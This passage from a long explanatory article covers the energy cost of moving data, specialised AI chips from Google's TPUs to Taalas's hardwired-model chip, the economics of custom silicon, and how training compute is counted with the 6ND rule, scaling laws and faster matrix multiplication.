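| Read one from a large memory on the same chip (megabytes) | 50 | 500 |
| Read one from main memory, on a separate chip | 640 | 6,400 |

A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy moving data, in large part because sending a bit along a wire takes energy in proportion to the wire's length. According to Hardavellas, fetching two operands from the far side of a large chip takes 1,100 picojoules, while the integer operation on them takes half a picojoule. Newer technology widens the gap, since arithmetic takes less energy as transistors shrink but a millimetre of wire takes about as much as before.

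Specialising the arithmetic therefore saves little energy in a program that spends most of its energy on memory. An ASIC still has to fetch the same data from the same memory chips as a CPU. The accelerators that Dally and colleagues describe are mostly memory. Memory covers about 80% of the area of Darwin's alignment unit and uses more than three-quarters of its power, and it covers 93% of the area of EIE, an accelerator for neural networks.

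The history of Darwin's design shows what engineers can do about it. To reconstruct a genome, a computer must find where millions of short fragments belong. A filter picks out likely positions for each fragment, and the alignment stage scores them. GraphMap, an existing program, filters thoroughly and passes on only about three positions per fragment, because alignment is slow on a CPU. Filtering is mainly looking things up in a large memory, which special circuits can't speed up much. Dally and colleagues estimated that hardware for GraphMap's own algorithm would run only 4 or 5 times faster than the software.

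They changed the algorithm instead, so that Darwin filters loosely and passes on 560 times as many positions. In software on a CPU, the new method was 2.1 times slower than GraphMap. Adding the alignment hardware then made the whole program 380 times faster. Alignment itself sped up far more than that, but filtering took as long as before and now dominated the running time, as Amdahl's law predicts. Dally attributes a further factor of 3.9 to using four memory channels, 15.6 to moving the filter's counters into memory on the chip, and 1.4 to running the two stages at the same time. The overall speedup, after accounting for the initial slowdown, is about 15,000, a tenth of the speedup for alignment alone. The two memory changes account for a factor of about 60.

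*Defying Moore*, an article about chips for deep learning, uses an extended form of Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI programs gain from better transistors. It divides a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by latency, the delay before a result arrives. For a large language model, the article puts the shares at up to 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving a chip design from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre technology fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits into the same area and lets them run about 2.2 times faster, which makes the arithmetic about 14.5 times faster. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it depends on other parts. If latency improves by a factor of 2.6, a middling assumption, the overall speedup is

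$$S = \frac{1}{0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6} \approx 2.9.$$

The article compares the model's predictions with measurements on two Nvidia GPUs, the V100 and the newer A100. The predictions for whole applications were mostly close but tended to be too high. For one recommendation system, the model predicted a gain of 1.8 times, but the measured gain was 1.2 times.

### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips have improved enormously over the years, partly because their transistors have improved. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tried to separate this effect from that of better design. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its size, power budget and generation of transistors. They then divided a chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicts to get the part due to better design, which they called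 the chip specialisation return.

Bitcoin-mining chips are the clearest case, because they compute only one fixed function, SHA-256. Between 2012 and 2016, their speed per square millimetre rose by a factor of 510. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so better design contributed a factor of about 1.7. The pattern was similar for more complicated chips. The fastest video decoders were 64 times as fast as the slowest, but made slightly worse use of their transistors. Over several generations of GPUs, frame rates in video games rose by a factor of about 16, and better design accounted for a factor of at most 1.6.

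These figures compare specialised chips with one another, so they leave out the original jump from a CPU to an ASIC. The best Bitcoin ASIC in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study was about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an old AMD processor. The ASICs differed from one another by a factor of about 600, so even the worst must have been around a thousand times as fast per square millimetre as the CPU. Designers can make that jump only once per task, however. After that, there are only so many ways to lay out a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and designers soon find the good ones. Fuchs and Wentzlaff use the term "accelerator wall" for the point where transistors stop improving and good layouts run out.

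According to a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the tasks that best suit specialised hardware are stable, well understood and easy to split into parallel parts, but designers also run out of improvements soonest on these tasks.

Neural networks were an exception in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data. Among FPGA designs for two image-recognition networks, published over a few years, the return from design rose by a factor of up to 6, partly because researchers had found ways to do the same calculation with fewer operations. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured. *Defying Moore* gives a more optimistic view of what design can still do for AI chips. It describes a 12-nanometre chip that, in modelling, outperforms two Nvidia GPUs, the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100. However, modelled performance is weaker evidence than measurements from a real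 chip, and Nvidia's designs also have to support work other than deep learning.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres, and calculated that Bitcoin chips could become at most 20 times faster and gaming GPUs 2.5 times faster. Manufacturers have since moved on to 3 nanometres, so this prediction placed the limit too early. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates a more distant limit, on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips. It adds up the least energy that switching, wires and leaking current could use. Its central estimate is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit floating-point operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors.

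## How specialised are the chips that train and run neural networks?

Nearly all neural networks spend most of their operations multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A chip that does this efficiently can speed up translation, image recognition or chatbots, so designers can gain a lot from specialisation without limiting a chip to one program. Some designers have specialised much further and built a chip for a single network. The table lists the main kinds of chip, roughly from the most general to the most specialised.

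| Chip | Built into the hardware | Left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Simple instructions on a few numbers at a time | Any program |
| GPU with matrix circuits | Thousands of parallel arithmetic units, plus circuits for multiplying small matrices | Any program, though only parallel ones run fast |
| Tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's AI chip | Circuits for multiplying large matrices | The network's design, size and weights |
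| Inference-only chip | Number formats and memory that suit finished networks | The choice of network and its weights |
| Single-model chip | One network and its weights | A few settings and small additions |

### Multiplying matrices in a grid

TPUs multiply matrices with a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described in the late 1970s. It is a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each tick of the clock. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs,

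$$a = 2x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad b = x_1 + 4x_2,$$

and the batch contains two examples, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The array needs four cells, each holding one weight. The left column computes $a$ and the right column computes $b$. On every cycle, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight and adds the product to the sum from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right. The value of $x_2$ enters one cycle after $x_1$, so that it meets the right sum.

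| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10 + 3 × 6 = 28 | |
| 3 | | 1 × 7 = 7 | 14 + 3 × 8 = 38 | 5 + 4 × 6 = 29 |
| 4 | | | | 7 + 4 × 8 = 39 |

The bottom row outputs 28 and 29 for the first example, and 38 and 39 for the second. The array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice, without writing partial sums back to memory. A grid of 256 × 256 cells uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it once.

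However, the array needs a steady supply of examples to keep its cells busy. A batch of $B$ examples takes $B + 2n - 2$ cycles to pass through an $n \times n$ grid of cells. With $n = 256$, a single example takes 511 cycles, and each cell works in only one of them. A batch of 10,000 takes 10,510 cycles, and each cell is busy 95% of the time.

A large grid also needs few instructions. In 45-nanometre technology, controlling one instruction in a complex processor takes roughly 30 picojoules, while multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers and adding the product to a sum takes about 1.5 picojoules. If each instruction does one such multiply-add, control uses 95% of the energy. The tensor cores that Nvidia added to its GPUs in 2017 are circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Using one instruction for all 64 would cut control's share to 24%. A 256 × 256 grid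 does 65,536 multiply-adds for each example, so the share falls well below 1%. These figures exclude the energy for fetching the numbers, which the grid reduces separately by reusing them.

### Google's first TPU

Google considered special hardware for its data centres as early as 2006, but found that the few programs suited to it could run almost for free on spare CPUs. In 2013 it projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double its demand for computation. Google then designed and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*. The chip did only inference, and Google bought GPUs for training.

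The TPU's grid had 256 × 256 cells and ran at 700 megahertz. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, that gives a peak of about 92 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with two chips that Google was using in its servers at the time:

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area (mm²) | 662 | 561 | under 331 |
| Rated power (watts) | 145 | 150 | 75 |
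| Peak operations per second (trillions) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Measured speed on Google's networks | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The measured speeds are averages over six networks, weighted by how much Google used each. On average, the TPU was about 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It did 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU when the power of the server around it is included, and 83 times as much when it is excluded. The often-quoted claim that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster and 30 to 80 times more efficient comes from these results.

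Part of the TPU's lead over the GPU came from its use of 8-bit integers, since the K80's peak in the table is for floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The TPU's control circuits took up only 2% of the chip, and it had no caches, branch prediction or out-of-order execution. Leaving out these features made its timing predictable. When one network had to give 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds, the CPU reached 42% of its top speed, the GPU 37% and the TPU 80%.

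The TPU's speed was limited by how fast it could read weights from memory. Each time it read a weight from that same network, it used the weight for 200 examples. It could read 34 billion one-byte weights a second, so it could do at most 6.8 trillion multiply-adds a second, or 15% of its peak. Using a computer model, Jouppi and colleagues found that a 50% faster clock would hardly have helped, but that the GPU's type of memory would have made the TPU 3.9 times faster on average.

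### Separate chips for training and inference

The same problem explains much of how designers now specialise their chips. In training, each weight read from memory serves a large batch of examples. A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an ordinary network uses all its weights for each one. Suppose a model has 31 billion one-byte weights and the chip reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory. The chip can read all the weights about 500 times a second, which limits a single user to about 500 tokens a second unless several chips share the work or the software produces more than one token per pass. Serving many users together produces more tokens from each read but doesn't raise the limit for each user.

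Google's eighth generation of TPUs, introduced in 2026, has one chip designed for training and another for inference, though both can do either job. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat) gives Google's own figures. The training chip, TPU 8t, works in groups of up to 9,600 with a combined peak of 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ per chip. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has 384 megabytes of memory on the chip, three times as much as its predecessor. Google chose this amount to hold the intermediate results that a language model stores about the text so far. Google says both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. In November it added two more systems, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, 8i Max is for models that work with very long texts, and 8tx is for confidential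 inference.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX goes further by doing without separate memory chips. Nvidia obtained the design in a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq. Each chip keeps about 500 megabytes of weights in memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and the compiler, the software that prepares a program for the chip, fixes in advance what happens on every clock cycle. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, with the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4. The hardware produced 3,431 tokens a second, while the fastest public service managed 870. The test favoured Groq because its hardware handled one request at a time on a private system, while the public services were shared among many customers. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second. Each chip holds so little that the model's weights alone fill about 62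 of them, whereas one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory and could hold the weights nine times over.

OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom for inference. The chip keeps the weights in ordinary high-bandwidth memory, which transfers 15.4 terabytes a second, the figure used in the sum above. Another article in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) coverage reports OpenAI's specifications for the chip, which has 64 sections, each with its own share of the memory, and draws 700 watts. Its peak speed is 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 13.4 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has a higher peak in both formats, but OpenAI claims that Jalapeño does more work per watt and responds faster. OpenAI took nine months to get the design ready for manufacturing.

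### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its first product, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it.

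Taalas measured HC1 generating about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts other specialised chips at about 2,000 (Cerebras) and 600 (Groq, before the new hardware) on the same model. Taalas also claimed 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 GPU at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The company puts HC1's power use at around 200 watts, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026).

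If the chip serves one user at a time, it uses about 12 millijoules per token at 200 watts and 17,000 tokens a second, or about 1.5 picojoules for each of the 8 billion weights. Reading a 4-bit weight from main memory would take about 80 picojoules at the 45-nanometre figures given earlier. The comparison is rough because the technologies differ. The chip's advantage per token is also smaller when a service is busy, because a GPU can share each read among many users.

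Taalas gave up a good deal in return. Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that compressing the weights to 3 and 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. Users can change the length of text the model handles and add small sets of extra weights, but they can't replace the model, which was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) guessed from a planned change of number format that building a new model into a chip takes a long time. But Taalas says that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models, and that it can turn a new model into a chip in two months.

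Model size is a harder limit to overcome. The next version, HC2, is meant to hold about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need 50 chips. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

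### Why nobody can hardwire training

Training changes every weight at every step. The small multiplication networks described earlier trained for 100,000 steps. If each step needed a new chip from Taalas's two-month process, training one of them would take over 16,000 years. So the weights have to be in memory that the chip can rewrite, and reading and writing them takes time and energy.

Training also has to keep results that inference can discard. In the three-weight network, the gradient for $w_3$ depended on $h$, the output of the first layer. Inference can discard $h$ as soon as the second layer has used it, but training needs it again to compute that gradient. Training a deep network therefore requires either saving such results for every layer and every example in the batch or recomputing them, which takes extra operations.

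Training can use short number formats for much of the multiplication, but it needs a more precise copy of the weights to add up the small changes from each step. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and a training step usually moves a weight by far less than the gap between one value and the next. If the chip rounded every weight to 4 bits after each step, most of the changes would disappear.

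Finally, researchers change their methods faster than engineers can replace chips. In July 2016, 90% of Google's deployed TPUs were running two kinds of network, multilayer perceptrons and LSTMs. The transformer appeared the following year, and a chip hardwired for LSTMs would have been obsolete almost at once. The TPU design remained useful because a transformer also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Vahdat says Google still has to guess several years ahead what its customers will need.

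### When does a custom chip pay for itself?

A custom chip has a large design cost, which its owner pays once, and a saving on every copy in use. If the design costs $F$ and each chip saves $s$ a year over a useful life of $L$ years, the owner breaks even at

$$N = \frac{F}{s \times L}$$

chips. Chip companies rarely publish these numbers. Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, so take that for $F$, and suppose that each chip saves $2,000 a year compared with GPUs doing the same work. Over three years the project breaks even at 5,000 chips. If a better model makes the chip useless after six months, it needs 30,000.

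A large data-centre chip can cost far more to design. If the design costs $500 million, with the same saving and a three-year life, break-even is about 83,000 chips. Few companies could use that many, but OpenAI trained a single model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The useful life in the formula ends when the chip stops being cheaper than the alternatives, even if it still works, so a good new GPU can shorten that life and raise the number of chips needed to break even.

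Reusing most of a design reduces the number of chips needed to recover its cost. If putting a new model on Taalas's existing platform costs $3 million, then with a six-month life and the same saving, 3,000 chips would recover that cost. This is equivalent to 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model, with each copy spread over 50 chips. A popular model could easily need more than 60 copies, but a research team that trains a new kind of network once and then moves on would never recover the cost.

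### The hardware lottery

Because of the break-even sum, companies build chips for methods that many people already use, and those chips make the same methods even cheaper to run. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to them, and the field worked on other approaches for two decades. GPUs, which engineers had developed for video games, turned out to do the necessary arithmetic well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker worries that the next good idea may also lack suitable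 hardware, and that more specialised chips make it harder to try.

Sparse networks, in which most weights or most neurons are zero, are a good test of how specialised the chips are. These networks need far fewer operations because multiplications by zero can be skipped, but a systolic array gains nothing from scattered zeros. If the weight of 1 in the example above were 0, the four cells would still take four cycles. A GPU can skip zeros only if they follow a set pattern, and even then Blackwell Ultra's peak speed with 4-bit numbers rises by only a third, from 15 × 10¹⁵ to 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

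Sparse methods can be faster on a chip without this bias. In 2019 Beidi Chen and colleagues published SLIDE, a program that uses a fast lookup method to find the neurons likely to be active for each example and ignores the rest. On a product-recommendation task, a 44-core CPU running SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100 GPU using the usual method, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. However, the network had an unusually large output layer in which only a few neurons mattered at a time, and SLIDE has not replaced GPUs for training large models.

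The mixture of experts is the kind of sparsity that became widely used. Each token passes through only a few of the network's many large blocks. Each block is still an ordinary matrix, so the chips can multiply it at full speed. It is hard to say whether this design spread because it is inherently better or because it fits the hardware.

Brain-like networks fit Hooker's argument less well. In a spiking network, a neuron sends a signal only when its accumulated input passes a threshold, as neurons in the brain do, and otherwise uses almost no energy. GPUs handle this badly, but Intel, IBM and others have built chips for it. In a 2021 review of results from one of these chips, Loihi, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel found that conventional deep networks gained little or nothing from it, while some brain-inspired networks ran with far less delay and energy than the best conventional methods.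 Those successes were on particular, mostly small problems, and none of today's leading language models is a spiking network. Suitable hardware hasn't been enough for spiking networks to succeed more widely, although spiking chips have received a tiny fraction of the investment that GPUs have.

The obvious reply to Hooker is that hardware follows demand. Google designed the first TPU after its engineers saw how much speech recognition they would have to run. Nvidia added matrix circuits to its GPUs once neural networks were popular, and Google doubled the bandwidth between TPU 8i chips to suit mixtures of experts. Jalapeño took nine months to design and a Taalas model took two, which suggests that hardware can now follow demand faster than it used to.

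This reply works for a method that already does well on existing chips, but not for one that would only show its value at a large scale, because nobody will pay for thousands of chips to find out. The transformer didn't face that obstacle because it suited GPUs from the start. It processes all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM processes them one after another. Hooker is probably right that hardware affects which ideas researchers try and how quickly those ideas spread. There is much less evidence that a far better way to train networks already exists and lacks only the right chip. Either way, the cost of training today's networks on today's chips is not a lower limit on the cost of learning in general.

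### How much has training already gained?

Comparing the first TPU with a CPU gives a rough estimate of the gain from specialisation. With 8-bit numbers, the TPU's peak was 92 trillion operations a second at 75 watts, and the CPU's was 2.6 trillion at 145 watts. The TPU's peak was therefore about 68 times as many operations per watt, even though the CPU had newer transistors. The gain is smaller for the floating-point arithmetic that training uses, and a reasonable guess is some tens of times over a CPU.

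AI developers have been getting that gain since they moved training to GPUs in the early 2010s, and most of it can't be repeated. For a 4 × 4 matrix instruction, removing all the control overhead would reduce energy use by only another factor of 1.3. Shorter numbers, better memory and better transistors still help, but together they at most doubled the work per watt in Google's latest generation of chips. The largest remaining gain, from building the weights into the chip, is available only for inference. Today's training runs already use specialised chips, so the 500-fold gap between a processor and a video-encoding ASIC doesn't mean that specialisation could make those runs 500 times cheaper.

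## How many operations does it take to train a neural network?

Whatever the chip, the number of operations in a language model's training run follows fairly closely from two other numbers: $N$, the number of parameters, and $D$, the number of tokens of training text. The usual rule is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP.

The 6 comes from three matrix multiplications of equal size. A layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $mn$ weights, and training it on a batch of $B$ tokens requires these three multiplications.

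1. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a sum. That is two operations per weight per token, or $2Bmn$ in all.
2. In the backward pass, the computer needs a gradient for each weight. It multiplies the error signal arriving at the output by the input that the weight received, and adds the result to a total for the batch. This takes another $2Bmn$.
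3. The layer before also needs an error signal. To get it, the computer multiplies each output's error by the weight and adds up over the outputs, for a further $2Bmn$.

In the three-weight network, multiplying the error of −1 by $h$ gave the gradient for $w_3$ (step 2), and multiplying it by $w_3$ gave the signal for the first two weights (step 3). Updating the weights takes a few more operations per weight, but this happens only once per batch, and a batch in a large run can contain tens of millions of tokens.

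### Counting one run

In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which gives the network's parameter count, dimensions, training tokens and GPU-hours. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the companies behind the strongest ones don't publish their parameter or token counts, so anyone estimating the operations used to train them has to guess both.

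DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, the largest part is a set of 257 blocks called "experts". Each expert contains three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million weights. One expert handles every token, and a small scoring layer picks eight of the other 256 for each token. The experts hold about 657 billion weights, but a token passes through only about 23 billion of them. The parts outside the experts, which every token uses, add another 14 billion.

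An idle weight needs no multiplications, so the $N$ in the rule is 37 billion. The training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The run used 222 billion operations per token, and about 60 times as many operations in total as EngGPT2's training. If every token had used every parameter, the run would have needed 18 times as many operations as it did.

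The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention multiplies intermediate results by one another, so a parameter count doesn't include these operations. Based on the published dimensions, each comparison takes about 82,000 operations per layer. DeepSeek trained mostly on passages of 4,096 tokens, in which a token has about 2,000 predecessors on average, so attention adds roughly 14% to the total. The share grows with the length of the passage. At 128,000 tokens, attention would take over four times as many operations as the weights do.

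Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them also adds operations. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from 6 to 8 per parameter per token. DeepSeek repeated only a few steps that take little compute, but it also trained a small extra module to predict one token further ahead, which adds about 4%.

Failed runs and experiments are harder to count. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the weights, but its published cost excludes prior research on the design and the data. Such research can cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for a minority of that.

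### Why not use a smaller network or less text?

Developers choose such large numbers because the results keep improving when they do, and improve in a predictable way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss on new text. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They found that the loss falls as a power of the compute, provided that the developer divides the compute well between parameters and tokens:

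$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Because the exponent is very small, cutting the loss by 10% takes about 8 times as much compute ($(1/0.9)^{20}$), and halving it would take about a million times as much ($2^{20}$). A common explanation is that a network learns frequent patterns first, so each further gain has to come from rarer patterns in the text.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the network about five times larger and using less than twice as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a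 quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points more than Gopher.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team had left the last layer's operations out of its count and had used training settings that worked badly for small networks. When they corrected for both, they got Hoffmann's answer.

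If a developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, then $D = 20N$ and $C \approx 120N^2$. A network ten times as large therefore needs a hundred times the compute, which is the main reason that training costs have grown so much faster than the networks themselves. In practice, developers now use far more text than this ratio suggests:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute by the rule (FLOP) |
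|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Hoffmann's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about $2N$ operations per token, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training. A developer who expects many users can reduce total compute by training a smaller network for longer.

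### The price of a smaller error

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and text:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because people's choice of the next word is partly unpredictable. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token.

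To halve both of the last two terms, a developer must enlarge the network by a factor of $2^{1/0.34} \approx 7.7$ and the text by a factor of $2^{1/0.28} \approx 11.9$. Compute is proportional to the product of network size and text length, so it rises by a factor of about 91. The loss falls by only 6%, to 1.81, and the typical probability rises from 14% to 16%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. In their version of the formula, halving the two terms takes about 49 times the compute and cuts the loss by 4%. Kaplan's law has no floor below which the loss cannot fall, and under it a 6% cut would take less than four times the compute. The compute needed for further progress therefore depends heavily on where the floor is, which researchers can only infer from the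 shape of the curve.

A reduction in loss of a few per cent can accompany a large improvement in ability. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla did much better on the exam. The scaling laws predict loss well, but they are of little use for predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

More recent work has extended the scaling laws to mixtures of experts, which neither of the original studies covers. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, models with more parameters in total but fewer in use per token reached a lower loss. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion parameters per token with an ordinary network of 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The two performed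 about equally well, but the mixture needed less than a seventh of the compute. Mixtures of experts need extra memory, however, because the chips have to store even the experts that are not in use.

Another revision drops the original laws' assumption that more text is always available. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the text at 200 million tokens and tested what extra compute could achieve. They trained several networks on the same text, with much stronger measures against memorising it, and averaged the networks' predictions. This matched the performance that a standard method would reach with about five times as much text. Extra operations can therefore replace some data.

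### Practice after reading

Since late 2024, developers have added a second compute-intensive stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model has to generate each attempt before training on it, so each token takes $2N$ operations to generate and $6N$ to train on, or $8N$ in total.

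Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on a million problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would involve 160 billion tokens and take about $4.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 1.4% of the pre-training compute. The share of chip time would be higher, because generating text one token at a time uses the chips less efficiently.

The share of training compute used after pre-training has grown quickly. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million GPU-hours to pre-train, and the training that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts took 5,000. DeepSeek then turned the same base model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. This took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the pre-training time, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, the company said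 the budget for this stage was over 10% of the cost of pre-training. Counting only the pre-training text in $6ND$ would seriously underestimate the operations needed to train a model mainly by practice.

### Could better mathematics cut the count?

All three steps behind the 6 are matrix multiplications, and the rule assumes that the computer does them by the schoolbook method. For two $n \times n$ matrices, this takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. Split each matrix into four blocks, and write $A_{12}$ for the top right block of $A$. The ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Strassen's method needs seven:

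$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= (A_{11}+A_{22})(B_{11}+B_{22}) & M_2 &= (A_{21}+A_{22})B_{11}\\
M_3 &= A_{11}(B_{12}-B_{22}) & M_4 &= A_{22}(B_{21}-B_{11})\\
M_5 &= (A_{11}+A_{12})B_{22} & M_6 &= (A_{21}-A_{11})(B_{11}+B_{12})\\
M_7 &= (A_{12}-A_{22})(B_{21}+B_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting the seven smaller products gives the answer. For example, the top right block is $M_3 + M_5$. The two $A_{11}B_{22}$ terms cancel, which leaves $A_{11}B_{12} + A_{12}B_{22}$, as required. A computer can apply the same trick to each of the seven products, and to the products inside those, which reduces the number of operations to about $n^{2.81}$.

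The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of $n$ that the number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since any method has to write out $n^2$ answers. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI released a preprint on 2 October 2026 that lowered the upper bound to 9/4, and a second on 24 November with a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The second preprint's theorem covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide, but OpenAI's formalisation in Lean, a program that checks proofs, doesn't cover division. The preprint argues by contradiction that an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to shrink certain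 networks that check whether the words in a list are all different, and OpenAI proved separately that those networks can't be so small.

For $n$ = 10,000, the schoolbook method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes a trillion multiplications, while $n^{2.25}$ is a billion. A thousandfold saving would make training much cheaper, but the exponent describes only how the count grows with $n$ and omits the constant factor.

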